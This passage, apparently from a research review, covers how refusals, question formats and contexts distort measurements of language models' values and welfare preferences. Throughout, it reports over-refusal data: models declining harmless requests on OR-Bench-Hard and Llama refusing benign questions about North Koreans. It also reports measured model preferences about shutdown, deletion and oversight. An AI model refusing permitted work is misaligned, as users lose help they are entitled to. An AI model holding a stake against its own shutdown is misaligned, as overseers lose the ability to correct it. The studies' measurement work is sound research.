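where θ is the model's standing on the benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. They then ran a factor analysis on the standings of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%.

One of the three factors is called refusal strictness. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, also answered fewer of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which look dangerous but are harmless. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, so OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, loads on this factor in the opposite direction from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

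A stricter model tends to refuse more harmful requests but answer fewer harmless ones, so an index that averages these two rates can hide differences in strictness. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 30% of harmless ones scores 60, and so does a model that refuses 40% and answers 80%. Subtracting this index would remove none of the difference in strictness from their value profiles. An index that averages the refusal rates for both kinds of request would separate the two models, with scores of 80 and 30.

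Correlations of 0.67 and 0.77 mean that the two kinds of test share only about half their variation (45% and 59%). Even a good measure of strictness leaves out how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In RefusalBench, Kimi was far stricter than Grok, but its refusal rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points between the harmless and the riskiest requests, while Grok's rose by 78.7.

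Strictness was also almost unrelated to the factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. A developer could therefore train hard for honesty without affecting the model's refusals. The label "truthfulness" is loose, since one of the two benchmarks behind that factor tests refusal of harmful requests. The statistical criteria disagree about whether there are two factors or three, but they all reject a single factor. An analyst who wants to adjust for safety training should therefore enter strictness, discrimination and truthfulness as separate variables. Each measures how a model behaves, not how much training it received.

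### What filtering removes

Deleting refusals can also delete the difference a study set out to find. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of 360 responses concerned feelings, such as how the model would feel about renting the person a room, and the other concerned actions, such as whether to help with housing.

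Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans in the first set and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set it refused 58 and 33. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. The usual filter would have removed all 154 refusals before scoring, and with them the most obvious difference between Llama and the other two models. It would have left 17 answers about North Koreans and 40 about Americans in Llama's first set.

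Putting the refusals back did not help. The team ran seven automatic measures of bias, and those that could tell responses apart mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased. With Llama as the judge, the rate of biased responses was 2.38 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as high when they were included. Including them made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. One word list showed a larger gap with refusals included, but only because "can" was on the list and matched "can't".

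Small details of the filter mattered too. One version did not match curly apostrophes, so it missed 20 refusals in the second set, and the ratio between the two nationalities fell from 1.76 to 1.15.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias in completed answers, and counting answers that open with a disclaimer separately. In the first set, disclaimers, unlike refusals, were more common for Americans (28 of 160 completed answers) than for North Koreans (8 of 137). Since the study used compressed copies of open models, a developer's external filter probably played no part in Llama's refusals. That doesn't show that the refusals express a value, because, as the team acknowledge, the words "North Korean" may simply trigger caution about sanctions.

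### Answers that are missing for a reason

Dropping refusals does little harm if they fall at random. Suppose two models would each support 60 of 100 policies and oppose 40. One refuses 20 questions at random, and about 60% of its remaining answers are still supportive. The other refuses 20 questions about policies it would oppose, so 60 of its remaining 80 answers, or 75%, are supportive. Its profile now differs from the first model's, even though their preferences are identical. Statisticians call the second model's missing answers "missing not at random", because the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

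Real refusals are often selective. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) asked models to predict how voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 American election. Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. The researchers excluded models that declined, and they warn that the rest may be unusually willing to give confident figures. Refusals also removed three of the eight models in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, so an average of its stated positions would mostly reflect what it told conservatives.

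Sometimes the analyst can see what a model's refusals depend on. In DeflectBench, GPT-5.5 labelled about 70% of the fallacies it agreed to write, and Grok about 31%. But GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request that mentioned a campaign or an intent to manipulate, so a larger share of the fallacies it wrote came from the debate-coach requests, where all four models labelled at least 89% of replies. Comparing the models within each type of request removes that distortion. No such comparison is possible when a model's refusals depend on the answers it would have given.

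### Estimating refusal and choice separately

A two-part model avoids forcing refusals and answers onto one scale. For model i and question q with options A and B, it could take the form

P(refuses) = σ(a_q(s_i − t_q))

P(chooses A, if it answers) = σ(c_q(v_i − u_q))

Here s_i is the model's strictness, and t_q is the strictness at which a model refuses question q half the time. v_i is the model's stance, and u_q is the stance at which a model that answers chooses A half the time. a_q and c_q set how sharply each probability changes. An answer provides evidence for both equations, and a refusal only for the first. If a model refuses a question 88% of the time and chooses A in 80% of its answers, the outcomes are 88% refusal, about 10% A and about 2% B. A full value profile would need several stances per model, one for each topic or dimension.

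The central assumption is that, for a given question and level of strictness, whether a model answers does not depend on what it would have chosen. The model whose refusals hid half its opposition breaks this assumption, so the second equation would overstate its support. The first equation also assumes that a single strictness score can predict which questions a model refuses. RefusalBench suggests otherwise, so strictness may need to vary by topic. The method also needs some answers to every kind of question. Anthropic's models refused all of the riskiest requests in that benchmark, so any estimate of their choices there would have to be extrapolated from less risky ones.

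Statisticians can relax the central assumption by letting refusal and choice be correlated, but to estimate that correlation reliably they need a change that affects how often a model refuses without affecting what it prefers. The debate-coach wording is unsuitable because it also changes what the models write. Running the same weights with and without an external classifier would be much better, though usually only the developer can do this for closed models. Kashif and colleagues describe another approach, steering a model past its refusals, but the answers then come from an altered model.

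Without such a test, the analyst can report a range, such as the distance of 0 to 0.4 between P and Q. Timoneda likewise treats refusal and stance as separate outcomes and bounds the effect of selective answering.

The two parts can also produce two trees, one for refusals and one for choices. P and Q are 0.4 apart on refusals and 0 apart on choices, while Q and S are 0 apart on refusals and 0.5 apart on choices. To build a single tree, an analyst has to give refusals a weight w and choices a weight 1 − w, which makes the distances 0.4w and 0.5(1 − w). Q joins P when w is below 5/9 and joins S when w is above 5/9. The analyst cannot estimate w from the data, because it expresses how far they think a refusal is a value.

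## Whether the groups recur under another test

If two models are neighbours in a tree because they share values, they should still be neighbours when researchers test the same values in another way. A grouping that appears in only one test is more likely to come from how the models handle that test.

A change of format can reverse a model's answer. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, researchers asked Claude Haiku the most it would pay in tax for a set of benefits, and its median answers ranged from \$575 to \$1,650 a year. When they asked it to vote yes or no on paying \$3,000 for the same benefits, it voted yes every time, even though the yes-or-no question gave it a lower income.

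A grouping can also recur for reasons other than values. Weak models misread questions in any format, so a split between weak and strong models would probably appear in every test. Habits also recur. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise nine models from their questionnaire responses in one language, then tested them in another. The best classifier picked the right model 78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The items a model left unanswered were part of what identified it, and a stable habit like that would produce groups as easily as stable values would.

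The second test also has to differ enough from the first. When Huang and colleagues gave their value questionnaire in Chinese, every model's scores correlated with its English scores at 0.954 or higher. But in English, the ten values ranked quite differently on the questionnaire than on the dilemmas.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Jason Hung (2026) kept the questions and the models fixed and changed only the instrument. Hung put 15 outcomes to eight models through five instruments, five times each. The outcomes concern model welfare, or what might be good or bad for an AI system itself, and include shutdown, repetitive work, losing memory between conversations and human oversight.

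The first of the five tests was the forced choice that Mazeika and colleagues used. In the second, the model predicted which outcome it would choose. In the third and fourth, the model could take points by accepting a penalty, which was raised in steps until the model stopped taking them. One of these two tests described the penalty in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth, the model had to give a rate of exchange between outcomes.

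Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Suppose one model accepts shutdown less readily than another under forced choice. If it also does so under every other instrument, the difference comes from the model. If the difference vanishes or reverses under other instruments, it comes from the combination of model, instrument and outcome.

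| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Ordering of outcomes common to all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Ordering common to all models but specific to one instrument | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that persist across instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the instrument | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

Differences between models make up about 21% of the total variation. Of that share, 87.6% changed with the instrument and 12.4% persisted across instruments. Estimation error alone would make some differences appear to change, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument had no effect. In those simulations, the share that appeared to change never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 78% and 93% when any one instrument or model was left out.

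The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in a model's profile would return with a new set of similar instruments. It is

G = m / (m + c/I + e/(I × R))

where m is the variance of the persistent differences between models (0.0279), c is the variance of those that change with the instrument (0.1963), e is the variance between repeats (0.3279), I is the number of instruments and R the number of repeats. With five of each, G is 0.348. With one instrument used once, it is 0.051. Doubling the repeats raises it from 0.348 only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

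When Hung averaged the profiles over all the models, only similar tests gave similar results. Forced choice and predicted choice correlated at 0.99, and the two rising-cost tests at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical rising-cost test and at −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative correlation could mean that the verbal test's scale was reversed, since Hung had to write part of its wording. The main result does not depend on the verbal test.

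The coefficients behind the average also varied widely between outcomes. The coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, so the differences between models were much the same under every instrument. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, the coefficient was zero.

Given these results, a tree built from one instrument is a poor guide to how models' preferences differ, at least on questions about their own treatment. The results are weaker evidence against shared values, because the 12.4% would also be small if models had nearly the same values and therefore few stable differences. The five models in the main analysis did have similar profiles when Hung averaged over instruments, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95.

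But much of what models share also depends on the test. The two common orderings in the table account for 47.6% of the variation, and 29.7 of those percentage points (about 62%) are specific to one test. Two models can therefore look alike on a single test largely because they react to its format in the same way.

The study has serious limits. Hung carried it out in English during a research sprint, collected the answers in under two hours, and never ran a planned test of behaviour. The analysis needs a score in every cell, so three of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes and Llama, dropped out because they left gaps. Claude gave usable answers to only 63.3% of the scored questions and refused 18.4%. It also gave zero as every scored exchange rate, which left no profile to analyse. Hermes often ran past the length limit, which makes its low correlation with Llama, which is built on the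 same base model, hard to interpret.

The remaining five models came from five different developers, so the study could not test whether one company's models still group together. Answers to welfare questions may also be unusually unstable, because human writing offers little guidance on how an AI should regard its own deletion.

Such estimates are uncertain when they are based on few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, for five models' safety scores across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work).

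### The same choice inside different tasks

Researchers can also keep the question format and change the task around it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, either with no context or while writing their reasoning as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes concerned human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival.

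Models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair.

Both results make sense if most of the stability comes from easy comparisons, such as between a nuclear war and a small debt. For the outcomes about human lives in seven regions, the correlation between two of Qwen's rankings fell as low as 0.42. Trhlik and colleagues did not build trees, but a tree based on all 50 outcomes would probably recur across contexts more reliably than one based only on the contested outcomes.

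In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the country rankings in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the randomness of sampling. A profile may therefore depend on the task even if it stays stable when the prompt is repeated or reworded. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive.

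All five models favoured Global South countries more than usual in the video script, and Global North countries more than usual with no context. When models shift together, every model's profile can change while the distances between the models stay the same. The same groups could then recur even though no single profile describes any of the models.

Someone who thinks models have stable values could object that context changes whose view the output represents. A video script is written in the user's voice, so the model may be predicting what that user would say. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot separate a change in preference from a change in what the model infers about the user.

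### Ratings, choices and written answers

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested how far a model's values carry over between formats. They gave 35 configurations of open models 5,144 situations and asked them to rate possible responses separately, choose between them, and write their own. Across the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median correlation between a model's orderings of Schwartz's ten values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and written answers, and 0.43 for ratings and written answers. It was 0.04 for a standard questionnaire and written answers.

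In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. But when it compared that response with others in pairs, it chose the other response all eight times, and its own answer dealt with legal options and safety.

Part of the drop for written answers comes from the scoring, because software had to infer the values in each text and five scoring methods often disagreed about the same text. But the correlation of 0.73 includes any ordering that all the models share, so it probably overstates how well the differences between models carry over, and a tree depends on those differences.

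### Self-description and behaviour

A more direct test is to check whether models that describe themselves alike also behave alike. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), each with a reliability of at least 0.93.

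Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models' behaviour differed in ways observers could see. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. The questionnaire's results also differed by format. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models (a correlation of −0.07).

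Verbosity came closest to recurring, with a correlation of 0.40, although the interval included zero. Verbosity is a writing habit, not a value, and most of the other traits also concern style, so applying the result to values assumes that values would behave the same way.

Self-described responsiveness also correlated more strongly with ratings by language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). A second test that uses AI judges could therefore confirm a grouping for reasons that people would not recognise.

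### Models with more than one ordering

Two models can have the same average even when their individual answers differ. For example, one model might be indifferent between saving a child and saving a doctor, while another follows a rule that protects children in half its answers and a rule that protects doctors in the other half. Both would save the child 50% of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to separate such orderings. They asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Such contradictions were too frequent and too large for independent noise around a single ordering to explain. The team therefore fitted

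P(i chosen over j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

where π_k is how often the model uses ordering k, α_k is how often it then picks at random, θ_ik is the score of person i in that ordering, and σ is the logistic function.

GPT-OSS 20B's average ranking was similar to Qwen 3.6 35B's and unlike DeepSeek-R1 14B's, but some of its separate rankings disagreed with Qwen's and some matched DeepSeek's. A tree built from averages could group GPT-OSS with Qwen and not show its similarities to DeepSeek. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had almost unrelated average rankings (correlation 0.06). That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a developer's models keep the same profile over time, though the two models also differ in size and generation.

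A model's answers can require several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. Explaining DeepSeek-R1's answers about the populations of American cities also required more than one ordering. Denver, the 19th largest city, ranked third in two of them and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and they have no independent evidence yet that the moral orderings correspond to anything inside the models.

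### Closer to people, or further away

The choice of test can even change the direction of a trend. Takemoto found that larger models were closer to human judgments, while Kirgis found that more capable models were further from them.

| | Takemoto | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose whom a car should spare | Rate how wrong an act is |
| Human comparison | Online experiment in 233 countries and territories | Representative sample of Americans |
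| Models | 75 configurations, from 0.27 billion parameters | 21 models, mostly large |
| Evidence for the trend | Fitted curve, allowing for model family | Positions on a two-dimensional plot |
| Result | Closer to people | Further from people |

The results may conflict partly because the studies tested different ranges of models. Takemoto's trend may partly reflect answers becoming less random as small models get larger, and most of the models Kirgis tested were probably already past that stage.

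The two studies also use different questions. People widely agree on some of Takemoto's nine factors, such as sparing more people instead of fewer, or humans instead of pets. Kirgis's trend came largely from loyalty and authority, which American conservatives weigh more heavily than liberals do. Capable models may give answers closer to people's where people agree, and take one side where people disagree. Measuring the trend separately for each factor in Takemoto's published results would partly test this.

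Distance from an average person is also a poor measure of agreement when people are divided. If 70% of people always save the child and 30% always save the doctor, the average person saves the child 70% of the time. A model that always saves the child is 0.3 from that average, while a model that picks at random is only 0.2 away, even though nobody chooses at random. Human answers to the car dilemmas seem to be divided in this way. Chawla and colleagues found that 59% of answers fitted an ordering that protects vulnerable people, and 26% fitted one that protects people of high status.

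So neither trend supports a general claim that capability moves models closer to human values or further from them. The conflict isn't evidence against convergence between models, because Kirgis's larger models mostly moved in a similar direction, which could bring them closer to one another even as they move away from the human average. Giving both tests to the same models would show how much of the conflict comes from differences between the tests.

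### A design that could separate the explanations

To separate values from capability and habits, a study would need several models from each developer, at overlapping levels of capability. Six developers with a weak, a middling and a strong model each would give 18 models and 153 pairs. Of those pairs, 18 would share a developer, 45 would share a capability level, and none would share both.

To check whether the groups recur, researchers would test every model on the same value conflicts in several formats. One could be a forced choice, with the options shown in both orders. Another could be a rating scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, to cancel the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found. In a third, the model could write advice, and people would record what it recommends. In a fourth, the model could be given a task in which it has to act. Researchers would use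 human surveys to choose the contested questions beforehand.

Each question would need several wordings and repeated runs, and reliability would need to be calculated for each model, because a group average can hide unstable members. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the models looked stable as a group because most defaulted to the same value, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed sides in 25 of 29 rewordings.

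Models should also answer the same questions twice, once with permission to abstain and once without. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that letting 24 models abstain when stating their preferences made those statements agree better with their forced choices. When the models could also abstain from the choices, agreement fell to around zero or below because so many answers were neutral.

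The study would also need control questions that have nothing to do with values, such as city populations or the one-word categories in Parikh's census, asked in the same formats as the values questions where possible. The researchers would calculate the distance between every pair of models on each instrument, then correlate those distances across instruments. They would also repeat one instrument to find the highest correlation they could expect. The pattern of correlations should differ depending on whether the groups reflect values or capability and refusal habits.

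| Source of the groups | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Developers' values | Models from one company are closer under every instrument and at every capability level, but not on the control questions |
| Values shared by capable models | Strong models are closer on contested questions under every instrument, after correction for noise, and more so than on the control questions |
| General capability | Models of similar capability are closer under every instrument, on control questions as well as value questions |
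| Response habits | Groups recur only between similar formats and weaken with balanced wording |
| Refusal habits | Groups recur in which questions models decline, but not in their choices |

Real data would probably show a mixture, and the study could estimate the size of each part. Parikh's pressure scenes come closest to this design so far, but they include only one kind of test.

Hung's figures suggest that using more instruments raises the coefficient more than repeating the same ones. When each outcome is asked about 25 times, the coefficient is 0.348 with five instruments repeated five times each, and would be about 0.57 with 25 instruments used once each. Since 25 different instruments would be hard to build, it may be more practical to concentrate on questions where models differ reliably, like the one about human oversight. Researchers would have to select those questions using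 models outside the main comparison, because selecting them on the same models would make stable groups more likely to appear by chance.
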